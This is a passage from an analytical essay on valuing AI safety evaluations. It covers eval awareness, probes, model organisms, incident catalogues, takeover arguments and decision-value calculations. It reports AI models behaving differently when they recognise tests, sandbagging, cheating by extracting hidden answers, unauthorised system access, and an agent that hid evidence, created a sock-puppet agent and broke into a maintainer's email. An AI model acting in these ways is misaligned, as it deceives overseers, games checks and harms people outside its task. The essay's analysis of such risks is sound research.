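OpenAI has also found that training a model to behave well in one area can improve its behaviour in others. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with data rewarding traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, and scores improved on 44 of 53 held-out alignment benchmarks. Using health-related data alone improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. However, models recognising that they were being tested could explain part of these gains.

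How far good behaviour generalises therefore depends on the training that produced it. An evaluator who doesn't know what that training was can't assume that a model which behaves well in one setting will behave well in another, and has to test it in many.

### Why similar tests add little

Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a test never flags an aligned model and misses 20% of misaligned ones. One clean result lowers the total estimated probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 1.5%. If the tests' misses are independent, five clean results lower it to about 0.003%.

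If half of those misses come from the 10% of misaligned models that recognise every test of this type, and the other misses are still independent, the total is 0.8% after five clean results. More tests of the same type can't lower it further, because the models that recognise them pass them all. If recognition causes all of the misses, the total stays at 1.5% after the first clean result.

Flags from similar tests also overlap. A confusing instruction that makes a harmless model look dangerous will probably do so in every copy of the scenario. Statisticians often express such overlap as an effective number of independent observations. For n test cases in groups of m, it is

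n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 400 simulated cases that Huang and colleagues used consist of 20 scenarios with 20 versions each, and the versions differ only in surface details. If ρ were 0.5, the 400 cases would carry as much information as 38 independent ones, and if it were 1 they would carry as much as 20. The repeated versions do help to measure a model's failure rate within each scenario. They just don't show how it would behave in a twenty-first.

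### More realistic tests

More realistic tests mainly raise the chance of catching a misaligned model, because the model has less reason to behave differently than it would in deployment. They can also reduce false alarms from models that treat an obviously artificial test as a game.

The most realistic method so far starts from real conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how OpenAI took about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed and replaced the previous model's response in each with one from an unreleased model. Graders then checked the new responses for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The typical prediction differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some standard benchmarks.

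This is strong evidence about common misbehaviour, but the method can't detect anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would go undetected and still happen about a hundred times in every 100 million. Past conversations also contain few opportunities to take power, so they can't show what a model would do if it had one.

Evaluators can instead make artificial tests more natural. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations, for instance turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. Internal signs that the model recognised a test stayed the same or fell in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task itself was plausible than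 on how realistic the scenario was, so realistic detail may not be the most important thing to change.

Google DeepMind designed its automated audit, Gram, to avoid leading the model into misbehaviour. Gemini models sabotaged their task in 2% to 3% of runs across 17 scenarios. Most of the sabotage came from overeagerness, such as treating the scenario as fiction or pursuing a target too literally. Removing threats or clarifying the rules brought sabotage close to zero. Checks like these make the remaining flagged cases more convincing.

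### Evidence from inside the model

If evaluators could tell when a model had recognised a test, they could give less weight to those runs and restore the value of some clean results. Suppose Test B is the same as Test A, except that three-quarters of models recognise it, whether or not they are misaligned. A clean run without recognition would then lower the total probability of catastrophe to 1.7%, as Test A does, while a clean run with recognition would leave it at roughly 5%.

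Discarding runs in which the model mentions a test isn't enough to remove the effect of test recognition on the results. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) studied models trained to write code in a slightly different style during evaluations. Removing every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning left a 7.0% difference in style between test and real-use settings. In a smaller experiment on a second model, the difference was 65.3%.

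Methods that read activations don't yet solve the problem either. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the symbol or the test in its reasoning. The symbol marked recognition that the reasoning didn't show. The researchers tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

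They consider this an easy setting in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous signs of a test. Failure here is a bad sign for harder settings. But the experiment didn't include the autoencoders from Anthropic, and the label worked poorly for the scenarios that matter most here. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the symbol's frequency from 5% to 94% on one set of harmful requests, but the frequency stayed below 1% on a set of workplace dilemmas for AI agents. Negative results on quiz questions don't settle whether these methods could detect that a model recognises a test during a long task.

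### Test models with a known answer

The 80% and 20% in Tests A and B are the hardest numbers to obtain, since nobody knows which ordinary models are misaligned. Researchers can instead train models to misbehave or to hide something, then count how many a test catches. This replaces a guess about the detection rate with a measurement, though it doesn't by itself make the test more sensitive. Testing harmless models gives the false-alarm rate in the same way.

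Measuring this precisely takes many models. If a test catches 16 of 20 models, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the Wilson formula gives a range of 58% to 92%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the total after a clean result could then be anywhere from 3.0% (if the test catches 58%) to 0.7% (if it catches 92%).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores its answers during training. An AI auditor with the autoencoder could identify this aim without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. But the auditor did not find significantly more of the model's individual quirks, and the method worked only when the autoencoder read a suitable layer.

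Models deliberately trained to be misaligned may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by itself. In an example from *AI Safety at the Frontier*, retraining with weak supervision usually recovered 86% to 99% of the performance of models trained to hide their abilities. On hard mathematics problems, however, it recovered only 36% from a model that could tell when it was in training, compared with 88% from one that could not. A detection rate measured on simple test models is therefore probably too high for models that can recognise tests.

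### Incidents in real use

Real incidents mainly make a flag more informative. An AI agent that deceives its user during ordinary work has less reason to think it is in a fictional scenario, so incidents come closest to the version of Test B with few false alarms. They also show how models behave in conditions that no evaluator thought to simulate.

METR's study of agents inside AI companies catalogued 44 misalignment incidents and graded each for how far the agent overstepped its authority and how deceptive it was. It found no clear long-term power-seeking outside artificial scenarios. The incidents are good evidence that current agents sometimes cheat or exceed their instructions, but they don't show the more persistent motive that a premise about takeover requires. For example, an agent that deletes files to finish a task faster has done harm without showing that it seeks power.

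The absence of serious incidents is weaker evidence, because a misaligned model may have hidden its actions or may not yet have had an opportunity worth taking.

### Scoring motive and capability separately

In their November 2026 framework, Huang and colleagues try to combine such evidence while keeping track of where it comes from. The motive score covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. The capability score covers autonomous action, cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. A third score covers the ability to evade monitoring. Separating these scores is useful for a premise model because better coding and a stronger tendency to deceive affect different premises.

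The product of the three scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across the models, but it isn't the probability that a model will escape control. Its correlation with the simulated failure rate was 0.84, but with only 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval also treats the models as independent, although several belong to the same family.

A model could get a worrying motive score without much power-seeking, because the score's highest components were generally sycophancy and bias in favour of AI. Some of the simulated cases also include instructions to misbehave. In one published example, the agent is told to keep a hidden copy of dangerous code, and the model fails if it does so undetected. Obeying is a real safety problem, but an obedient model with no aims of its own might fail this test as easily as a scheming one. As evidence that AI systems would seek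 power themselves, the failure therefore has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than readers might expect from the word "motive".

Huang and colleagues also used the scores to choose what to fix. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples addressing its weakest motive components, which lowered its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it further, to 22%. Both figures come from the same 400 cases, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to different kinds of scenarios. The improvement from Anthropic's training on near-copies did not carry over to such scenarios.

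## Why do researchers disagree about where uncertainty can be reduced?

Researchers disagree about which open questions evidence could settle. Some would start by studying what AI systems can do, and others by studying their motives and training. Still others think the risk depends mainly on much stronger systems that nobody can test yet, or on how governments and companies would respond in a crisis. Some sceptics want much stronger evidence of danger before they take the risk seriously. Many researchers combine several of these views.

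### Testing capabilities first

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, relied on the argument from inability. She said researchers knew at the time that AI models were safe because even a model doing its best to cause harm couldn't do anything very bad.

Capability tests also let people with opposite expectations agree on what to do. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a FAR.AI talk, attributes much of the AI policy debate to different intuitions about how fast AI will progress. In an if-then commitment, a company promises specific protections if a test finds a specific dangerous ability. Someone who expects that ability next year and someone who expects it in 2060 can both accept the promise.

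*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) names two assumptions behind this approach. One is that if a model doesn't show an ability in tests, it probably can't use that ability to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see milder forms of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form appears.

Recent tests cast doubt on the first of these assumptions. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests alone did not establish this. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested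 with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A capability score for such a model partly reflects its willingness to follow rules, which is a propensity.

The forum post *measuring is not enough anymore*, by someone who built a task for METR's test suite, raises a different objection. It compares the time-horizon trend to Moore's law, which gave chipmakers a pace to match. If AI companies treat the trend the same way, measuring capabilities also makes them advance faster.

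### Moving on to motives and training

Barnes expected tests of alignment, or of how well developers can control a model, to become more important later. As it becomes clear what models can do, developers have to base their arguments on motives and safeguards instead of capability.

Anthropic has to make this kind of argument in its August 2026 risk report. It judges severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere to be very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with repeated tests, together they support a stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness, such as models learning to hide their aims.

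Studying the training process could provide a different kind of evidence. Barnes suggests checking whether training rewards obvious cheating. Researchers could also deliberately build a deceptive model, put it through a company's normal training and see whether the deception survives. A result about a training method stays useful longer than a test score because it is relevant to every model developers train the same way.

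But a bad motive matters much less in a model that can't act on it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a misaligned model isn't always dangerous, and that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a criminal. Barnes also considers capability tests a foundation for alignment tests, because evaluators need to know whether a model can fake its results. Researchers who would start with capabilities therefore disagree with those who would start with motives mostly about timing.

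### Systems much stronger than today's

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks the decisive problem is controlling superintelligence permanently. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. In that reconstruction, he compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing it would mean writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, even as the system rewrites itself. People would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. If he is right, finding no problems in a current model should barely lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

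Researchers who expect a smaller gap can still worry that capabilities and propensities will change suddenly with scale, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

Barnes replies by concentrating on systems only somewhat stronger than today's. Suppose doing a great deal of alignment research takes level 5 on a ten-point scale of capability, and carrying out an elaborate deceptive scheme takes level 6. If monitoring and other constraints lower a system's ability to scheme by two levels, a level 5 system can do the research while being three levels short of the scheme. People could then use it to help make the next system safe. This plan fails if AI passes through the intermediate levels in a few months.

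Thorstad argues that the leading theory of power-seeking falls well short of answering the questions that tests leave open. Showing that power would help an AI achieve its goals doesn't show that the AI would pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, the theory must also show that an AI would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that it would pursue some power.

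Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards, and an agent that has been shut down can't move to any other state. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour states that keep more options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and never leave. The same theorem then implies that most arrangements favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as shutdown, in which case the number of options doesn't predict what it will do. Counting arrangements also ignores training. Most of us would help an old woman across the street instead of robbing her, and it isn't just luck that we have those values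 rather than the opposite ones.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but weaker evidence that the risk is low, because a gap in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Thorstad also notes that GPT-4o refused a request to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a model does when it can take actions, as Claude Sonnet 4 could in Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests.

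Thorstad concludes that the argument for power-seeking needs more specific assumptions about how AI systems learn and what environments they train in. Experiments on current systems can inform those assumptions, so even someone who wants to rely more on theory has a reason to study current training methods.

### Whether people would stop a misaligned system

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, puts much more weight on how people would respond. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as one person facing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk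 "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and somewhat lower if governments intervene.

Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between companies, governments and the public. During an emergency, ordinary people might not know whether AI was out of control or a government was abusing it. Companies may also keep developing AI because they expect their rivals to. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. He would slow development now, until governments and companies have built the means to slow it later.

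Alignment failures would be much less dangerous if people could reliably stop a misaligned system. Nobody can stage the crisis that would fully test whether they could, but there is evidence on parts of the question, such as how quickly companies notice that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic announced three of them in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while preparing material for METR, because its earlier search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's willingness to look is encouraging, but the delay in finding the fourth case is less reassuring about how soon it would notice a system that was trying to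 hide.

### Waiting for harm or a clear demonstration

One AI expert surveyed for Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) complained after reading a text on AI risk, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Thorstad holds that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, but doesn't ask people to wait for harm. Thorstad writes that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

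Such a high standard makes sense because people who search hard for alarming behaviour will usually find some, and most of it may have nothing to do with taking power. Serious harm in the real world is harder to explain away.

However, anyone who would raise their estimate sharply after a demonstration also has to lower it if none appears. Suppose someone gives alignment difficulty a probability of 0.40. They give a clear demonstration within two years a probability of 0.5 if alignment is difficult and 0.02 if it isn't. A demonstration would raise their estimate of catastrophe on Carlsmith's chain from 5.1% to 12.1%. Two years without one would lower it to 3.3%.

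A demonstration might also be less clear than sceptics hope. Barnes told Filan she worried less about models hiding everything perfectly than about suspicious signs that looked like ordinary training faults. She also worried that there was no agreement on which signs should make developers stop. If Yampolskiy is right that people get no second chance, the harm that would convince a sceptic could be the catastrophe.

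### Where the arguments collide

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which claims divide optimists from pessimists. Their study, first released in December 2025, covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. They had language models break the guests' arguments into claims about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and fill in unstated premises. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and found no invented content.

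For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs. The researchers then used the models to search for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of claim | Share of claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
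|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts account for two-thirds of the root disagreements, although they make up well under half of all the claims. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, while pessimists tend to expect it to have goals and abilities that nobody intended.

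This is encouraging because researchers can test causal claims with experiments and check forecasts against later events. But the study relied on podcast guests, who are not a random sample of experts, and used language models to do the sorting. It also counts how often arguments conflict, which doesn't show how much resolving a question would change anyone's estimate.

Field's survey suggests these beliefs also come in clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we could always turn them off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in another cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

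Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AIs with different goals would still seek similar things, like power and survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. It is also plausible that concern leads to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

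Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technology and the fourth an ordinary news story. Opinions hardly changed, though only 87 people reached this part of the survey. The group comparisons are even weaker evidence because there were probably only seven safety researchers, given that their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh.

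### Different starting probabilities

People can disagree about what to study even when they agree on the total risk. Suppose Maya and Tom both accept Carlsmith's figures except for feasibility and alignment difficulty. Maya is almost sure that developers can build the systems but thinks alignment will probably be manageable. Tom thinks the opposite. The table shows shares of maximum information.

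| Premise | Maya's probability | Maya's share | Tom's probability | Tom's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.95 | 1% | 0.27 | 35% |
| Incentives | 0.80 | 6% | 0.80 | 6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.27 | 35% | 0.95 | 1% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 0.65 | 11% | 0.65 | 11% |
| Scaling to disempowerment | 0.40 | 24% | 0.40 | 24% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1% | 0.95 | 1% |

Maya and Tom both estimate the total probability of a misalignment catastrophe at 5.1%, but Maya would study alignment and Tom would study capabilities. Learning for certain that alignment is difficult would raise Maya's estimate to 18.8% and Tom's only to 5.3%.

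They would also react differently to the same partial evidence. Suppose a study of training methods gives a result that is four times as likely if alignment is difficult as if it is not. Maya's total rises to 11.2%, while Tom's rises only to 5.3%, because he was already nearly certain. Tom might call the study uninformative, which is true for his estimate but not for Maya's.

### Different models of how a catastrophe happens

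Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and people to develop countermeasures to each new threat. He thinks breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants would block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail.

Researchers disagree partly about whether people could recover from a failure, which can matter more than how often failures happen. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 1% a year and the years are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a century is then 63%. If every failure is permanent, that is also the chance of catastrophe. If people recover from 99% of failures, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1%. If failures were instead ten times rarer but always permanent, it would fall only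 to about 10%. A propensity test could help estimate how often failures happen, but not whether people would recover from them.

### Different readings of the same result

One incident that Christiano used in the lectures leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent hid evidence from the software's maintainer, created a second agent that posed as a user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

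Christiano takes this as an example of AI systems learning to game the way people grade them. Someone else might think the agent was only trying too hard to complete a hacking task. Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 9.3% if Christiano thinks such an incident is four times as probable when alignment is difficult, but only to 5.7% if the other person thinks it is 1.2 times as probable.

The details of an incident can narrow this gap. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A harmless model might attack a system it believes is simulated, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad motives. Deceiving a real maintainer is harder to excuse, unless the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test.

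Readers who agree about what a result shows for today's models may disagree about what it shows for much stronger ones. In the earlier illustration, a flag from the better propensity test raised the total to 10.8%. Suppose the result either applies fully to later systems or doesn't apply at all. Someone who gives it a 90% chance of applying should raise the total to 10.2%, while someone who gives it a 10% chance should raise it only to 5.7%. Evidence about whether findings carry over from one generation of models to the next could therefore reduce their disagreement more than another test of the same model would.

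### Different deadlines

The time available also affects which premise is uncertain. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%. He estimated a roughly one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting us control it.

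If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives. The estimate is approximate because the 10% allows for some slowing down. Capability is still uncertain over such a short deadline. Learning whether superintelligence will arrive within the year would provide about 37% of the maximum information, and learning whether it would take over if it did arrive would provide about 41%.

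Researchers also disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, and a short timeline may not leave time for slow research. If the chance of it arriving were one in three each year, a three-year theoretical project would have only a 30% chance of finishing before it did. Someone who considers superintelligence a distant prospect might put the yearly chance closer to 2%, which would give the project a 94% chance. Those who expect it sooner may favour tests that give an answer within weeks, even if they think theory would eventually teach us more.

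## When is an evaluation worth paying for?

Learning about the risk of a catastrophe is useful to a funder only if somebody would act differently because of it. Share of maximum information measures only how far an answer moves a belief, not whether the answer would change what anyone does. Decision value is the expected gain from being able to choose differently after learning a result.

*Information Value Theory* (Ronald Howard, 1966) sets out the idea with the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. If the company learned its exact costs, it would adjust its bid a little, and its expected profit would rise by about 4%. If it learned the lowest rival bid instead, it could bid just below that bid or stay out, and its expected profit would double.

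Decision analysts distinguish between two versions of this quantity. The expected value of perfect information is what it would be worth to learn the answer to a question for certain. The expected value of sample information is what a real study is worth, given that its results can mislead. Both use the same formula:

decision value = expected cost of the best choice now − average expected cost of the best choice after the result

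No study of the question can be worth more than perfect information about it. If the probabilities are right, neither the study nor perfect information can have negative value, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a misalignment catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and a government can eliminate the risk by paying 0.03 L for a precaution, such as a long delay in deployment. On Carlsmith's figures, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.051 L, so the government takes the precaution.

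Now suppose the government can first run Test A, the better of the two propensity tests in the earlier illustration. A flag raises the total to 10.8%, and the government keeps the precaution. A clean result, which has a 62% chance, lowers the total to 1.7%. Dropping the precaution then saves 0.03 L in exchange for an expected loss of about 0.017 L. Before subtracting the cost of the test, its decision value is

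0.62 × (0.03 − 0.0166) × L = 0.0083 L

Test B, which misses most misaligned models, is worth nothing here. A clean result lowers the total only to 4.8%, so the government would take the precaution whatever the test showed. Bringing the total below 3% would take clean results from seven independent, equally weak tests.

The cost of the precaution matters as much as the quality of the test. The next table gives the decision value, in thousandths of L, of learning for certain whether a premise is true, and then of running each test.

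| Cost of precaution | Choice without research | Alignment difficulty | Feasibility | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of L | Take it | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% of L | Take it | 18.0 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 5% of L | Take it | 30.0 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| 6% of L | Skip it | 27.4 | 12.4 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
| 10% of L | Skip it | 11.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 15% of L | Skip it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

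Research is worth most when the precaution costs about 5.1% of L, because the choice is then so close that even Test B could change it. If the precaution costs less, the government takes it by default and only good news can change the choice, while if it costs more, only bad news can. At 15% of L, learning about any single premise is worth nothing, because confirming it would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe to 12.8% at most.

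Studying two premises together can be worthwhile even when a funder who judged the two studies separately would reject both. For example, if alignment difficulty and scaling to disempowerment both turned out to be true, the total probability of catastrophe would rise to 32%, and the government would pay 15% of L to remove the risk. There is a 16% chance that both are true, so learning both answers is worth 0.027 L.

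The value of a test also depends on who decides whether to take the precaution. Suppose a developer had to pay the precaution's full cost, 3% of L, but would bear only a tenth of the loss. Its expected loss would be at most 1.3% of L, even if it learned that alignment is difficult. No test result would persuade it to pay for the precaution, so the test would be worth nothing to it. The same test is worth 0.0083 L to a government that counts the whole loss and can require the precaution.

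### Comparing two projects

To compare research projects, a funder also needs to know how likely each one is to produce its result before the decision:

net value = decision value × chance of success in time − cost

If L is only $1 trillion, the amount of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, Test A is worth $8.3 billion. If there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the government would act on the result, the test would still be worth $8.3 million. So when an evaluation could change a choice this large, its price seldom decides whether it is worth running. Price matters more for deciding what to fund first, because money and skilled researchers are limited.

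Consider two hypothetical projects that cost $2 million each and inform the choice about the 3% precaution. The propensity project develops Test A, takes a year and has a 60% chance of working. The autonomy project takes three months and has a 90% chance of working. It tests whether AI systems can do what the feasibility premise requires. If they can, they pass 95% of the time, and if they can't, they pass 20% of the time. If they fail, the total drops to 0.8%, which gives this test a decision value of 0.0068 L.

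Suppose also that each year superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, after which the results would come too late to use. The autonomy project then has about a 0.8 chance of succeeding in time, and the propensity project about 0.4. The table shows these chances multiplied by the decision values, again in thousandths of L, with one input changed at a time.

| Inputs | Autonomy project | Propensity project |
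|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Feasibility has a probability of 0.95, not 0.65 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Precaution costs 10% of L, not 3% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Propensity project's chance of success in time is 0.7, not 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Test A catches 50% of misaligned models, not 80% | 5.4 | 0 |

The autonomy project is worth more than the propensity project at Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of feasibility, but less once that probability rises above about 0.79. By 0.95 the autonomy test is worth nothing, because even if a model failed it, the total probability would be 4.3%, still high enough to justify the cost of the precaution. Anyone convinced by recent capability results that the systems are feasible should therefore prefer the propensity project. That doesn't apply to tests of abilities that remain in doubt, such as evading monitors for long periods.

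Whether the propensity project is worth paying for depends mostly on Test A's catch rate. A clean result could change the choice only if the test catches at least 59% of misaligned models. An evaluator who expects models to recognise the test might reasonably doubt that it catches that many.

A second study usually adds less than the first. Two versions of Test A with independent errors are worth 0.0130 L together, so the second adds 0.0047 L to the first one's 0.0083 L. If both versions make the same errors, the second adds nothing. The autonomy and propensity tests together are worth 0.0098 L, less than the 0.0151 L sum of their separate values, because one good result is often enough to drop the precaution. With the 15% precaution, however, two answers were valuable only together. Funders therefore have to compare combinations of studies as well as individual ones.

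### Asteroids, nuclear war and the value of research

Formal calculations of this kind are rare for catastrophic risks. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) makes one for three global catastrophic risks (GCRs): asteroids, comets and nuclear war. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett does not choose a value for L. He compares precautions by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar, then works out the most that research could cost and still improve that ratio.

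The example compares tracking and redirecting asteroids, which costs $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone, which costs $1.8 trillion. If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, asteroid tracking reduces the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as food storage. If it includes nuclear war, food storage does better, because the same stockpile would help people survive either disaster. Perfect information about the risks and the precautions is worth $400 million when nuclear war is left out and $2 billion when it is included.

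I would treat the $400 million figure with caution. Without nuclear war, asteroid tracking was the better choice in 99.9% of Barrett's simulations, so research could almost never change the decision. By Howard's definition, the value of that research should be close to zero. Barrett acknowledges that his formula can assign a positive value to research that leaves the best option unchanged.

But his comparison shows how much the choice of risks can matter, and the same is true for AI. Suppose the 3% precaution also removed the independent 5% route to catastrophe from the earlier illustration. After a clean result on Test A, the total would still be 6.6%. Test A would then be worth nothing, because the government would keep the precaution even after a clean result.

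Barrett expects real research to fall short of perfect information. He also notes that no single well-funded decision-maker has reducing catastrophic risk as its main aim. Different agencies, companies and charities control different precautions, and each has other goals. He suggests starting with a rough model that covers many risks, then using value-of-information calculations to decide which parts to study in more detail.

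### Information and burden

Regulators need to know how much testing they can reasonably require. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, discusses what proportionality means in practice, drawing on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office organised.

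An evaluation is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if no equally effective evaluation is less burdensome, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues would judge how informative an evaluation is by asking whether it reflects real conditions, can detect meaningful changes in performance, is closely tied to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.

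One recommendation is to start with cheap tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. For example, suppose a malicious user wants an AI system to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the model is shown the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Passing is less conclusive, because the model might still fail without the help. Two more realistic and expensive tests, BountyBench and CyberGym, can then provide stronger evidence.

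Running the full test only on models that show the capability or propensity in a screening test can save a lot of money. If the screening test costs $10,000, the full test costs $200,000 and 70% of models are screened out, the average cost falls from $200,000 to $70,000 per model (all three figures are invented). But this assumes that the models screened out would also have shown nothing in the full test. That is usually true of capabilities, as long as the model is trying, but not of propensities, because models may behave better in an obviously artificial test. A clean screening result for a propensity is therefore a poor reason to stop testing.

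Mougan and colleagues consider it an open challenge to measure how informative an evaluation is and weigh that against its burden. They have no single measure of informativeness, because one test may be more informative than another about some aspects of a risk and less informative about others. Decision value would provide a common scale, but only for people who agree on the decision and the probabilities.

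The first of those conditions is within evaluators' control. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises them to identify the decision before they build the test. Its example is a decision about whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. If the concern is about employees of the infrastructure companies, there is little point in testing whether the system can research a target from outside, because employees already know the target. The ability to move undetected through an internal network matters much more.

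Gekker and colleagues also recommend that experts agree on what level of ability counts as dangerous while a test is being designed. Otherwise the experts may argue about the threshold after seeing the score, and a test that seemed decisive may change nothing. Gekker and colleagues warn that missing a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release, while an overly strict test can block useful systems and make people less willing to trust a later warning.

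### How funders set priorities

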